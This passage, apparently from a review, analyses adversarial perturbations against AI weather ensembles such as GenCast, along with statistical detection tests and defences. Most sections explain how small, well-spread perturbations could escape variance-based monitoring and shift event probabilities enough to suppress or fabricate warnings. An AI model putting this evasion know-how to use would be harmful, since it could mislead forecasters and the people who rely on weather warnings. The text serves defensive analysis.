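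A similar doubt applies to the fractions skill score, which compares the share of each neighbourhood that has extreme rain in two forecasts, with 1 for perfect agreement. Outside the target box, AOWF scored 0.47 at single grid points and 0.58 in neighbourhoods five degrees wide, while all the guided forecasts scored above 0.95. Small shifts in a storm's position have little effect on the score, but when two members have separate noise, a storm can occur in one and not the other.

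Ueyama and colleagues also recorded the output of the denoiser's main processing layers at every sampling step and compared it with the output for real reanalysis states. With AOWF, the two outputs were closest around steps 13 and 14, then diverged sharply both inside and outside the target box. With guidance, they stayed close outside the box and changed inside it by an amount that depended on λ. Separate noise could explain part of AOWF's late divergence, since members with different noise settle on different maps in the late steps.

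The evidence inside the target box is harder to dismiss. In several cases, including India and Mozambique, AOWF removed the rain without any increase nearby, while guidance moved some of it into neighbouring areas, as one would expect, since the moisture has to go somewhere. AOWF's changes to temperature and wind were also largest high in the atmosphere, whereas guidance concentrated its changes in the lower and middle layers, where heavy rain of this kind mainly forms.

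This contrasts with the Amphan case, in which Imgrund and colleagues saw the storm rain out over the ocean. The lead times may account for the difference, since a false forecast passes through five steps of GenCast's own dynamics over two and a half days but only one over 12 hours. Neither study tested its results against the laws of physics. Ueyama and colleagues mention the obvious test, starting a conventional physical model from the perturbed state, but warn that perturbations out of balance with the rest of the atmosphere may quickly die away in such a model.

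### From medians to event probabilities

Neither study reports an event probability, but both allow some inferences about one.

The results are clearer for removing rain. AOWF brought every extreme grid point below the threshold in all 219 events. If each attacked forecast was one random member, the chance that an attacked member kept its extreme rain, averaged over the events, was below about 1.4% (with 95% confidence, since 0.986²¹⁹ is about 0.05). The chance in the clean forecasts is unknown, but it was probably high in many cases, because Ueyama and colleagues chose events whose extreme rain GenCast had reproduced 12 hours ahead. These results are good evidence that a perturbation can remove an event from almost the whole ensemble, at least at a lead time where the members are still similar.

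For the fabricated extremes, a median exactly at the threshold means an event probability of 50%. So, roughly, a noise increase of 0.08% made GenCast forecast a 50% chance of a wind or temperature that a typical city might see once in a century. Without the attack, the forecast would usually put that chance near zero.

Quite different ensembles can have the same median. At the full budget, the attack might have raised the wind by about 30.7 m/s in every member, which would make the event practically certain. Alternatively, it might have raised the wind by 35 m/s in about 73% of the members at every city and by 2 m/s in the rest. The median of five members would then also rise by 30.7 m/s on average, but the probability of the event would be about 73%, and the members' winds would have a standard deviation of about 15 m/s.

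A forecaster would react differently to an ensemble whose members all agree on a hurricane-force wind than to one in which a quarter of them show an ordinary day. The large disagreement in the second might signal to them that something was wrong. Imgrund and colleagues could have told the two cases apart by pooling the spread of the five members over all 100 cities, using forecasts they had already run.

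The averages also don't show how many cities the attack succeeded at. If we assume that no city's median rose by more than 60 m/s, an average rise of 30.7 m/s means that at least 41% of the cities saw a rise of more than 10 m/s. The true share is probably much higher, because only very uneven results would produce that minimum. The share is less certain for rain, because a few very large totals could have raised the average.

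In their detection analysis, Imgrund and colleagues interpolated between their noise budgets to find the noise needed at each target, and extrapolated when an attack had not reached the threshold within the 0.25% limit. Both older attacks failed to reach it within that limit at least once, but Imgrund and colleagues don't report whether the new one ever did.

On their conference poster, Imgrund and colleagues claim that a single satellite can "reliably control any aspect of the weather forecast", which goes beyond these data. They measured three surface quantities at one lead time and showed three historical cases. Judging reliability requires the share of targets reached, but the paper reports only averages. They also perturbed the finished analysis, so the experiments do not directly show what a satellite could do.

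### Checks by other researchers

Imgrund and colleagues released their code, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a refutation of the city experiments. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) discuss the attack without rerunning it in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for the European Union's Destination Earth initiative. They call the attack's ability to escape monitoring "claimed" and note that attacks on AI weather models have so far happened only in theoretical settings. They still treat the attack as credible, because the leading models are public and harmful changes are much easier to compute for a neural network than for a physical model.

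Related experiments on GraphCast agree with parts of the result. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models* (Froelich and Engelke, 2026) describes attacks on tropical cyclone forecasts by the operational version of the model at 0.25°. The attacks steered the tracks effectively, as in the Katrina case, but the attacked forecasts had unrealistic gradients of temperature, wind and geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure surfaces), and they blurred the storms even more than GraphCast normally does. A version of the model retrained to keep fine detail had the same problem. GraphCast makes one forecast at a time, so these results don't show how an ensemble would respond.

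*Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) used NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with neural networks, to simulate a more severe version of the June 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest of North America. The researchers adjusted the model's starting state eight days before the peak by gradient descent. After 50 steps, a small change to the starting state produced a forecast hotter than every member of a 75-member ensemble, and the optimisation took a third less computing time than the ensemble. But this is a single optimised forecast, so it gives no estimate of how likely such heat would be if the whole ensemble started from the altered state.

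Nobody seems to have repeated the published attacks on GenCast at its full resolution of 0.25°, the version that *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) compares with a newer model. The calculation for latitude suggests that the finer grid would not protect it. Going from 1° to 0.25° multiplies the number of points both near the target and worldwide by about 16, so N/n stays the same, and so does the change an attacker can make to an area's average. A finer grid also lets the attacker use smaller patterns. The main new obstacle would be memory, since each pass through the denoiser would handle about 16 times as many values.

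## How small the perturbations are and whether they would be noticed

Imgrund and colleagues limited their perturbations to a 0.25% increase in noise and described them as statistically indistinguishable from natural noise. Whether this is true depends on what the percentage measures and how a weather centre would check for the change.

### From one satellite to a limit

The limit is meant to represent an attacker who controls one polar-orbiting satellite, which scans the Earth's whole surface about every 12 hours and can therefore influence every grid point. About 100 weather satellites supply data to ECMWF's assimilation system, so Imgrund and colleagues reason that each accounts on average for roughly 1% of the total observation error, the error in the measurements. They use the background error as a lower bound for the observation error, which is typically larger. Because they cannot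 determine any particular satellite's contribution, they assume one with less influence than average and set the limit at 0.25%.

To convert this into degrees and metres per second, they ran GenCast one step ahead throughout each evaluation year and subtracted the ERA5 state for the same time. They then averaged the variance of the difference over all grid points and forecasts, separately for each variable. If each forecast was a single random member, this method somewhat overstates the background error. A member of a well-calibrated ensemble has about √2 times the error of the ensemble mean, because its own random variation adds to the uncertainty of the weather.

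### What the percentage measures

Imgrund and colleagues limit the increase in noise to "0.25 % of the standard deviation of the background error". Read literally, this means that the perturbation's standard deviation ε is 0.0025 times the background error's standard deviation σ. The other reading is that the total noise grows by 0.25%. Independent errors add by their variances, so the total standard deviation is √(σ² + ε²), and setting it to 1.0025σ gives

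ε = σ √(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.071σ

This is 28 times the literal value. If GenCast's temperature forecast for the next 12 hours is typically off by 1 °C, the limit is 0.07 °C on this reading and 0.0025 °C on the literal one.

The second reading is almost certainly right. In their conference slides, Imgrund and colleagues write the altered input as the true state plus natural noise of variance σ² plus the attacker's noise of variance ε², which is the sum used here. The budget of 0.07 that Ueyama and colleagues took from the original implementation is also consistent with this reading.

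The table converts noise increases into perturbation sizes.

| Noise increase | Size of the perturbation, relative to σ | Increase in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.05% | 3.2% | 0.10% |
| 0.08% | 4.0% | 0.16% |
| 0.25% | 7.1% | 0.50% |

The noise increase is proportional to the square of the perturbation, which explains why the forecast changes grew more slowly than the budget. When the noise increase is five times larger, the perturbation is only 2.2 times larger, so the roughly threefold rise in rain over that range seems to be slightly more than proportional to the perturbation.

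### "0.1% of the measurements"

The attack by Imgrund and colleagues optimises a change to every variable at every grid point, in both of the analyses that GenCast receives. They write in their abstract that it changes "less than 0.1 % of the measurements", which a reader would naturally but wrongly take to mean that it alters only about 5,000 of the 5 million values in a state.

The figure matches the noise increase of about 0.08% that was enough, on average, to fabricate extreme wind or temperature. This percentage is relative to the noise, not the data. If the attacker concentrated a perturbation of this size in a thousandth of the values, each would have to change by about 1.3σ instead of 0.04σ, which would be much easier to spot.

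### A test on the variance

Weather centres already check incoming data with hand-written rules that compare each observation with its neighbours in space and time, and with the best estimate of its value. Imgrund and colleagues argue that these rules are designed for natural errors and would miss a small, deliberately chosen change, so they tried a stronger test that looks for extra variance in the whole analysis.

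The chi-square test used here assumes that the error at each value is normally distributed and that the defender knows its natural variance exactly. The test divides each error by its standard deviation, squares it and adds up the results. For n independent errors, the sum averages n, with a standard deviation of √(2n). With 5 million values, the sum averages 5,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 3,160, or 0.06%. Increasing the standard deviation of the errors by 0.08% adds about 8,000 to the sum, or 2.5 standard errors. Increasing it by 0.25% adds about 25,000, or 8 standard errors.

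Imgrund and colleagues applied the test to the smallest noise increase that reached the extreme-weather threshold at each target. The table gives the probability of detection.

| Attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The test result depends on the size of a perturbation and not on how it was made. The older attacks are easier to detect only because they need more noise to reach the threshold, so the table mostly repeats the earlier comparison of attack strength.

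These figures also count against reading the percentage literally. On that reading, a perturbation at the limit would raise the variance by only 0.0006%, a hundredth of the test's standard error, so the test would flag any perturbation within the limit about as often as it flags a clean analysis. It could hardly have caught 46% of DP-Attacker's temperature perturbations, which on average reached the threshold within the limit, and only 3% of the new attack's.

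The largest forecast changes came from perturbations at the full 0.25%, which a test on 5 million independent values would almost always detect. The 3% detection rate applies to perturbations about half that size, which are only just large enough to produce an extreme event.

### The false-alarm rate

A test also needs a cut-off, which determines how often it flags a clean analysis. Lowering this false-alarm rate lets more attacks through. Imgrund and colleagues state neither the false-alarm rate nor the number of values they used, although both affect the result. They say only that the number of grid points and variables limits the sample.

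Extra noise can only make an alarm more likely, so a test that flags 1% of clean analyses must flag at least 1% of attacked ones. The reported results therefore imply that the false-alarm rate was at most 0.20%, if the test used the same rate for all three variables.

If we assume 5 million independent values and the average noise increases that the paper reports, about 0.08% for wind and temperature and about 0.05% for rain, a false-alarm rate of five in a million gives detection probabilities of 3.0% and 0.2%. These are very close to the published ones. The match doesn't prove that the paper used this rate, because detection was estimated separately for each attack and the noise needed differs between cities. But it suggests that the test allowed far fewer false alarms than a weather centre would need. The table shows the detection probabilities at other false-alarm rates, for a centre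 that tests two analyses a day.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Detected at 0.05% | Detected at 0.08% | Detected at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 a year | 47% | 81% | practically 100% |
| 1% | 7 a year | 23% | 58% | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | one in 16 months | 7% | 29% | practically 100% |
| 0.0005% | one in 270 years | 0.2% | 3% | over 99.9% |

If the assumptions of the test held, a centre willing to investigate seven false alarms a year would catch more than half of the wind and temperature attacks. That is far from reliable, but well above 3%.

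The number of values tested matters as much as the cut-off. A test on one variable uses only 65,160 grid points and has a standard error of 0.55%. Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would detect only 9% of perturbations at a noise increase of 0.08%, and 23% at the full limit. Testing both of GenCast's input states together, rather than one, would double the sample to 10 million values. At the strictest false-alarm rate in the table, this would raise detection at 0.08% from 3% to 20%.

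A defender can also pool analyses over time, since the attacker has to keep up the manipulation. If noise increased by 0.08% in each of five successive analyses, a pooled test at the strictest rate would have an 89% chance of detecting the change. This figure is optimistic, since errors in successive analyses are related and the attacker could spread smaller changes over more of them. Still, it supports the recommendation by Mahendran and colleagues that operators of AI forecasting systems monitor continuously for anomalies.

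### Errors that are neither independent nor exactly known

Real errors in an analysis are correlated. If the background forecast puts a front 100 km too far east, the temperature, wind and humidity are wrong at many neighbouring points at once. The analysis therefore contains far fewer independent errors than values. If 5 million values are equivalent to only 50,000 independent ones, the standard error of the variance rises to 0.6%, and a perturbation at the full limit shifts the variance by only 0.8 standard errors. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test would catch it about 1% of the time.

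A defender also doesn't know the natural variance exactly, and it changes with the weather and the supply of observations. To notice an extra 0.16%, they have to know it more accurately than that. If it varied by 1% from day to day, even the 0.5% added by the largest perturbation would be hidden by that variation. The defender doesn't know the true state of the atmosphere either, so in practice they would have to measure the errors against a forecast that has errors of its own.

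Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that the variances are neither constant nor precisely known, and present the test as a best case for the defender. They conclude that if even this defender rarely detects the attack, a real one has little chance of doing so. The argument is fair for tests of total variance, apart from the strict cut-off they seem to have used, but it doesn't extend to tests of other properties.

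### Structure that the test ignores

The chi-square test sums the errors without using their locations, so it is poor at detecting a perturbation concentrated in one area. If an attacker put the whole budget into 1% of the grid points, the perturbation there would be ten times as large, about 0.7σ, and would raise the local variance by half. If the errors were independent, the statistic for a test on that area alone would be about 80 standard errors above its expected value, compared with 8 for the global test. A defender would have to search many areas, but this would raise the cut-off only slightly.

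The attack probably doesn't concentrate its budget this much. Ueyama and colleagues found that AOWF left a smaller share of grid points almost unchanged than their guided perturbations did at any strength. A perturbation spread widely over the globe is harder for a local test to detect.

The correlation between errors can help a defender too. Natural errors are mostly smooth, so they contain little variance at the smallest scales. Suppose the finer half of all possible patterns normally holds 1% of the error variance. A perturbation at the limit adds 0.5% of the total variance, and if all of it fell into those patterns, their variance would rise by half. A test restricted to fine patterns would easily detect this, even though the total had barely changed. Whether it would work on the real attack depends on how rough the perturbations are, which neither study reports. They need not be smooth,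 because the budget limits only the mean and standard deviation of each variable.

A defender could also check for physical consistency. Away from the equator, for example, large-scale winds roughly balance the pressure pattern, and a perturbation that changes one without the other disturbs this balance. Imgrund and colleagues agree that physical inconsistencies could reveal the attack, which has no physical constraints, but they argue that unperturbed analyses also violate such constraints because of measurement errors. They add that a general anomaly detector might flag real extreme weather, which is anomalous by definition.

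Both replies are reasonable, but neither settles the matter without a measurement. For a test to be useful, the perturbations only need to violate the constraints more than natural errors do, which can be checked without labeling the weather itself as abnormal. The rain experiments give some hope, since AOWF's changes to the atmosphere looked less realistic than the guided ones. The guided changes would be harder to catch this way.

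### The same change in the satellite's data

All of these tests apply to the finished analysis, but an attacker with one satellite would have to alter its measurements, and by a larger amount. The assimilation combines each measurement with the background and with other measurements, so it passes on only part of any alteration. If a satellite's data had a weight of 1% at some grid point, as an equal split between 100 satellites would suggest, moving the analysis by 0.07σ would mean moving the measurement by 7σ, which a check against the background forecast would probably reject. The weight could be much higher, because far fewer than 100 satellites measure the same quantity at the same place within 12 hours. At 10%, the measurement would have to move by only 0.7σ, which is within its ordinary error.

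The argument for the 0.25% limit starts from a satellite's share of the observation error, which doesn't determine how much weight its data carry. Imgrund and colleagues say the limit clearly underestimates what control of one satellite could do. This may be true where a satellite is the main source of data, such as over a remote ocean, but false over Europe or North America, where balloons, aircraft and ground stations measure the same air.

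## Other ways of making an ensemble random

From Imgrund and colleagues' description, the members of the ensemble they attacked seem to have differed only in their sampler noise. Weather centres also vary members by starting them from different states, drawing random numbers inside a network that forecasts in a single pass, or running several models. Like sampler noise, these methods stop an attack only if the members respond to the same perturbation in different directions, so that its effects cancel.

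### Members that start from different states

ECMWF's ENS gives each of its 50 members a different version of the analysis. It builds these versions from singular vectors, the fastest-growing patterns of error, and from an ensemble of data assimilations, a set of parallel assimilations that shows how uncertain the analysis is (Cheon, *Sonny-ENS*, 2026). In the GenCast preprint, Price and colleagues took the starting perturbations from ERA5's ensemble of data assimilations.

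If an attacker has changed the analysis X by δ, and the centre then adds its own perturbation ηₘ for member m, that member starts from

X + δ + ηₘ

so the attack is part of every member's starting state. Parallel assimilations don't avoid this, because each of them would take in the same altered satellite data.

How an attack affects each member depends on how curved the model's response is. Suppose the wind at a city is 12 + 4x + cx², where x is the strength of some pattern in the starting state and varies between members with a standard deviation of one. An attack that raises x by a small amount d changes the wind by about (4 + 2cx)d. If c is 0, the effect is 4d in every member, and the different starting states only add noise around it. If c is 4, the attack weakens the wind in about 31% of the members, but the average effect is still 4d. The average effect is zero only if the ensemble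 is centered on a peak or trough of the response. With a wind of 12 − x², for example, raising x strengthens the wind in half the members and weakens it in the other half. An attacker would then look for another pattern to change.

An attacker needs no extra computation to find a pattern that works on average, because they can draw a new starting perturbation at each update, along with the new sampler noise.

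Perturbed starts also widen the ensemble, but this gives limited protection. In the earlier wind example, an attack that added 4 m/s raised the forecast chance of wind above 20 m/s from 2.3% to 16%. If perturbed starts add independent variation with a standard deviation of 3 m/s, the ensemble's standard deviation rises from 4 to 5 m/s, and the same attack raises the chance from 5.5% to 21%. The attack then multiplies the forecast probability by about four instead of seven, but the forecaster sees a higher probability than under the same attack without perturbed starts.

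In principle, adding enough noise to the starting state would guarantee protection. The distributions of clean and attacked starting states would then overlap, so the total variation distance V between them, which limits the change in any event probability, would be below 1 from the outset. Suppose a centre added independent normal noise as large as the background error to each of the 5 million values in an analysis. A perturbation at the 0.25% limit would still shift the whole state by about 158 standard deviations, so V would be practically 1. Reducing the shift to one standard deviation, and V to 0.38, would require noise 158 times the background error, which for temperature could mean more than 100 °C. This may be part of the reason nobody has yet built a weather model with certified robustness, as Imgrund and colleagues note.

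### How AI models respond to perturbed starts

GenCast's lead over ENS was almost unchanged when Price and colleagues dropped the perturbations to its initial conditions for the published evaluation. Most of the ensemble's useful spread therefore seems to come from sampler noise.

Perturbations to the initial conditions matter more for a deterministic model, which has no other source of differences between ensemble members. When Price and colleagues turned GraphCast into an ensemble, the perturbations from data assimilation gave too little spread, so they added further random fields. The ensemble was still consistently overconfident, and it beat ENS on only 27% of targets. This overconfidence would help an attacker, because a given shift is larger relative to a narrow spread.

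Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, compared four ways of perturbing the initial state. They ran three deterministic models, GraphCast, FuXi and SFNO, from 50 perturbed states each. They examined the Pakistan floods and the China heatwave of August 2022 in detail and also scored the forecasts worldwide. Two of the methods add smooth random fields that ignore the weather of the day. The other two use bred vectors, which are made by running the model from a perturbed and an unperturbed state, scaling down the difference between the two forecasts and repeating the process. They therefore contain patterns that the model amplifies.

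The simple random fields gave about the same skill and about as realistic a spread as the bred vectors. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of perturbation. None of the ensembles matched ENS or ECMWF's own AI ensemble, and all the models did better on extreme temperatures than on extreme rain.

The random fields were large. In one method their standard deviation was 35% of each variable's normal variation, so where temperature usually varies by 5 °C, they would typically change it by 1.75 °C. That is 25 times the attacker's limit, which is about 0.07 °C if the background error is 1 °C. Members whose starts differ this much could respond quite differently to the same attack. But the result also suggests that how members diverge depends mainly on the model's own dynamics, which all members of a single-model ensemble share. Almeida and colleagues measured forecast skill and did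 not run the direct test, which would be to add one adversarial perturbation to all 50 starts.

### Where the spread grows

Cheon's study tracks the noise through Sonny-ENS, a small AI ensemble that gets its randomness from dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during each forecast step. Cheon ran one of its networks with eight members from 121 starting times in 2019. At the first step, dropout caused 3.8 times as much variation within 20° of the equator as poleward of 45°. But over the next three days, the spread in the large-scale flow grew by a factor of 4.2 near 50°N and only 1.5 at the equator.

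The map of this growth closely matched the Eady growth rate, a measure of how quickly storms can develop from temperature contrasts (correlation 0.91). The network therefore amplifies differences where the real atmosphere would, regardless of where the noise was added. It should amplify an attacker's perturbation in the same regions and in every member. If the perturbation and the ensemble spread grow by the same factor, the shift caused by the attack stays the same size in standard deviations of the ensemble.

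GenCast's small-scale variation behaves less like weather. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, by Hisu Kim, Jin-Ho Yoon and colleagues, compares the wind energy at jet-stream height in a year of GenCast forecasts for 2021 with that in ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. At the scale of highs, lows and typhoons, GenCast's spread grew much as it does in the real atmosphere. At scales below about 400 km, energy fell with lead time in the physics-based forecasts, but in GenCast it drifted upwards and levelled off as it would in white noise. The rotating and diverging parts of GenCast's wind also became equally strong, as they are in random noise. Four versions of GenCast and ECMWF's AI ensemble had the same defect.

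Kim suspects that this is leftover diffusion noise. If so, it only adds scatter around the attack's effect, and averaging over members removes it. It could also help an attacker slightly, because a forecaster checking for unphysical fine detail would find it in clean forecasts too.

### Models that forecast in one pass

Many newer AI ensembles don't use diffusion. The network takes the current weather and some random numbers, and computes a member's next state in one pass. ECMWF put a model of this type, AIFS ENS, into operation in 2025. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, the noise enters in the processor, the middle part of the network. The model has 229 million parameters and a grid spacing of about 30 km. ECMWF trained it on reanalysis for 1979–2017 and on its own operational analyses for 2016–2023.

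Google's counterpart is WeatherNext 2, GenCast's successor. It is based on FGN, the model presented in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. In Cheon's comparison for 2022, FGN's score was 6.3% lower (better) than that of Sonny-ENS, which narrowly beat the operational GenCast.

Developers train these models directly on the continuous ranked probability score, the members' average distance from the truth minus a credit for their distance from one another. Both AIFS ENS and Sonny-ENS compute the training score from only two members, x₁ and x₂. The usual formula gives too little credit for spread with so few members, so Cheon used the "fair" version:

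½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

where y is the true value. This is zero if the truth lies between the two members, and otherwise it is the distance from the truth to the nearer one. If the true wind is 11 m/s, members of 10 and 14 score 0, while members of 12 and 14 score 1. According to *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), AIFS ENS uses an "almost fair" variant.

Training has to backpropagate through everything that produces a member, because the score can only be calculated from finished members. This would take a great deal of compute with GenCast's 39 denoiser calls per step, but it is routine with one pass. Cheon fine-tuned Sonny-ENS on forecasts of 24 to 72 hours, which take two to six consecutive passes. An attack on a two-day forecast needs almost the same calculation, but takes the gradient with respect to the analyses instead of the network's weights.

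In a model that makes one pass per step, the exact gradient of a two-day forecast runs through four passes with a 12-hour step, or eight with a six-hour step. On GenCast it would run through about 160, or eight with the approximation that Imgrund and colleagues used. An attacker on a one-pass model can therefore use the forecaster's actual model and avoid weakening the attack by simplifying it. They could also use the saved computation to average over more random draws.

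Randomness protects one-pass models no better than it protects GenCast, because the attacker can still optimise the average over new draws. Dropout resembles the image defence mentioned earlier, which switched off parts of a classifier at random and failed completely against an averaged gradient. The ensembles also have similar spreads, with a spread-to-error ratio of 0.99 for Sonny-ENS and just below one for GenCast, so a shift of a given size would be about equally large relative to either spread. One model could be much safer than the other only if it responded less to small changes in its input.

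Some models don't sample and instead output the parameters of a distribution at each grid point, as *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* notes. An attacker wouldn't need to average over draws from such a model, and could optimise the event probability directly because it would be a smooth function of the input.

Nobody appears to have published an attack on AIFS ENS, FGN or WeatherNext 2, so their vulnerability can only be inferred from how they work. The closest evidence comes from GraphCast, which also makes each step in one pass but has no randomness. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) describes a two-stage attack on cyclone tracks. The attack first looks for an altered forecast in which a tracking program would find the desired track, then for a change to GraphCast's inputs that produces this forecast. The second stage can fail even with an exact gradient,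 because there may be no change within the size limit that produces the forecast.

The attacker would also need the model's weights. The weights of AIFS ENS are public, and Almeida and colleagues used them to generate their own forecasts. To attack WeatherNext 2 without its weights, an attacker would have to compute the perturbation on another model.

### Cheap gradients for the defender

One-pass models could also make adversarial training more practical. In this method, developers attack the model during training and teach it to give the correct forecast anyway. Imgrund and colleagues expect this training to need too much computation for leading models, or to make their forecasts worse.

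Computing time may no longer be the main obstacle to adversarial training. Cheon trained Sonny-ENS in 2.7 days on one graphics card, while the first version of ECMWF's ensemble took 896 GPU-days on much faster cards. If every training step included an attack of ten updates, Sonny-ENS would need about a month on the same card.

The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid. Mahendran and colleagues point out that small changes in the atmosphere often should lead to very different weather, so a model trained to ignore them would lose forecast skill. They advise such training only where small changes alter the forecast but shouldn't. Developers would first have to tell those cases apart from ordinary chaos.

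### Mixing different models

Mahendran and colleagues also suggest combining several models. They consider an attacker who wants to hide an extreme event that a model only just forecasts. If the forecast combines several models, the same perturbation has to hide the event in all or most of them, and in some cases there may be no perturbation that does this and is small enough to pass as natural noise. They add that disagreement between the models could show up as a larger spread, giving forecasters a reason to be less confident. They present this as a possibility and report no experiment.

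The added models protect the ensemble because they agree about real weather but respond differently to small changes in the input. They are described as having similar decision boundaries, but that similarity would help the attacker, since a perturbation that crosses one boundary would tend to cross the others.

The earlier calculation for members with different noise also applies to different models. If K models are equally sensitive, their gradients have correlation ρ, and the attacker has all their weights, the largest effect an attack can have on the average of the K models is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K) times the largest effect it can have on a single model.

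| Models combined | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 79% | 87% |
| 4 | 50% | 66% | 79% |
| 10 | 32% | 57% | 74% |

Four unrelated models would halve the effect, which would help but not be decisive against an attack that raised the wind by about 30 m/s at its full budget. Nobody has measured ρ for weather models. It is unlikely to be zero, since the attack tuned to GenCast kept about half its effect on GraphCast. In one case, though, Ueyama and colleagues found that it didn't reduce typhoon rain over Japan enough. Separately trained copies of one model probably help least. Sonny-ENS pools three such copies, and using only one makes its score 0.8% worse, which suggests they differ little.

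Pooling gives a firmer guarantee if the attack doesn't affect some of the models at all. Suppose a centre combines 50 AI members with 50 physics-based ones, and the probability of a storm without an attack is 90% in both groups. An attack that removes the storm from every AI member but doesn't change the physics-based ones lowers the combined probability to 45%. In general, the attack can't change the combined probability by more than the total weight of the models it affects.

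Physics-based models are the natural choice for the unaffected part. Mahendran and colleagues argue that harmful perturbations exist for them too, but that finding them takes too much computation and time for such attacks to be feasible. This probably overstates the difficulty for an attacker with the resources of a state. ECMWF looks for fast-growing perturbations of its physical model whenever it computes singular vectors, and Ueyama and colleagues cite studies that used physics-based models to search for small changes that would weaken storms. But the attacker would need one perturbation that worked on both types of model within the same budget.

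### Checking AI forecasts against physics-based ones

A centre could also keep the models separate and use one to check the other. Imgrund and colleagues consider a version in which forecasters run a physics-based model whenever the AI model predicts extreme weather. This keeps most of the AI model's speed advantage, but they reject the approach for two reasons. If an attack hides a storm, the AI model predicts nothing extreme, so nobody runs the check. If the check contradicts a predicted storm, the physics-based model may be wrong, because AI models have predicted some extreme events earlier and more accurately.

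The first objection applies only to checks triggered by an extreme forecast. ECMWF runs AIFS ENS alongside its physics-based ensemble, so its forecasters can compare the two every day. A storm missing from only one of them would stand out.

The second objection is stronger. According to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), AI ensembles do better than physics-based ones on record-breaking heat, so an AI forecast of a record may well be correct even when the physics-based ensemble doesn't predict one. Attacks are also likely to be much rarer than natural disagreements. Suppose the two ensembles naturally disagree strongly about an extreme event in one forecast out of 100, and an attack causes such a disagreement in one out of 10,000. Only about 1% of the disagreements would then come from an attack.

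A disagreement can still be a reason to investigate. Forecasters could run the AI model again from another weather centre's analysis. If the storm appeared with only one analysis, the difference would have to come from the inputs, or from the random draws if the ensembles were small. This would not prove an attack either, because unaltered analyses also differ. In Cheon's tests, starting Sonny-ENS from ECMWF's operational analysis instead of ERA5 made its day-one score 9–14% worse. The centres also share many satellites, so altered data could reach both analyses, though each assimilation system would weight the data differently.

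## What a shifted distribution does to weather warnings

An attack on an ensemble does harm only if it changes someone's decision. If a harbour master closes the port whenever the chance of a gale exceeds 30%, an attack that raises the forecast from 40% to 90% has no effect, because the port would close either way. The harm depends on the probabilities at which people act, and on how many other forecasts and forecasters come between the ensemble and the decision.

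### The cost-loss rule

The standard model of such a decision has two numbers. Protection costs C whether or not the event happens, and an unprotected user loses L if it does. If the event has probability p, going unprotected costs pL on average, so the user should protect when

p > C/L

Suppose a builder would pay €20,000 to secure a site and would lose €100,000 if a gale hit it unsecured. C/L is 0.2, so the builder should secure the site when the chance of a gale is above 20%. In the earlier wind example, an attack that added 6 m/s to the mean raised the forecast chance of wind above 20 m/s from 2.3% to 31%. The builder would pay to secure the site against a gale that will almost certainly not come. If the true chance is 31% and an attack lowers the forecast to 2.3%, the builder leaves the site unsecured.

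An attack that raises a forecast probability from 2.3% to 31% changes decisions only for users whose cost-loss ratio lies between 0.023 and 0.31. A user with a ratio of 0.5 takes no protective action in either case, and one with a ratio of 0.01 takes it in both. To mislead a particular user, the attacker needs to move the forecast past that user's threshold, and moving it further doesn't change the user's decision.

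Sampling error is unlikely to protect the builder. If an attacked ensemble has 50 members, each with a 31% chance of showing the gale, more than ten of them will show it about 94% of the time.

### Thresholds in use

The Met Office chooses the colour of a public weather warning from a matrix of how likely the weather's effects are and how severe they would be. It uses yellow for minor disruption that is likely or severe disruption that is unlikely, and red only for severe disruption that is very likely. A fabricated 31% chance of a destructive gale could therefore justify at least a yellow warning, but not a red one. Forecasters also judge impact partly from factors outside the ensemble, such as waterlogged ground or holiday traffic, which an attacker cannot change.

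The US National Weather Service has traditionally asked its forecasters for about 50% confidence before they issue a winter storm watch, which tells people to prepare, and about 80% before they issue a warning. At thresholds like these, a false 31% probability would mislead private users such as the builder without producing a public warning. An attack meant to suppress a warning could be quite small, since lowering a probability from 85% to 75% might be enough.

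ECMWF's extreme forecast index uses no fixed weather threshold. It compares the ensemble with the model climate, the range of weather that the same model produces for that place and season:

EFI = (2/π) ∫₀¹ (p − F(p)) / √(p(1 − p)) dp

F(p) is the fraction of today's members below the value that the model climate stays below with probability p. The index is 0 if the ensemble matches the climate and 1 if every member exceeds everything in the climate. According to ECMWF's user guide, values from 0.5 to 0.8 are a sign of unusual weather, and values above 0.8 are a sign of very unusual or extreme weather. If the climate wind in the example has a mean of 8 m/s and a standard deviation of 4 m/s, the clean forecast has an index of 0.41, and adding 6 m/s raises it to 0.83. ECMWF developed the index for its physics-based ensemble, where an attacker could change it only if the altered analysis also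 distorted the physics-based model's forecast.

Humanitarian agencies release money when the forecast probability of a disaster passes a set threshold. The United Nations' emergency fund tested this approach in Bangladesh in 2020. Preparations began when a river forecast gave more than a 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood. That forecast came from the Global Flood Awareness System, which feeds ECMWF's physics-based ensemble into a river model. Full action followed only when Bangladesh's own flood centre forecast, up to five days ahead, that the river would rise 85 cm above its danger level. An attacker who shifted the ensemble could have triggered the preparations, but would also have had to mislead the flood centre's forecast to trigger full action.

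### False alarms and concealed storms

The cost-loss model also gives the harm of a wrong decision. The table uses the builder's figures to compare the average cost under attack with the average cost of the right decision.

| True probability | Forecast after the attack | Builder's decision | Average cost | Average cost of the right decision | Harm |
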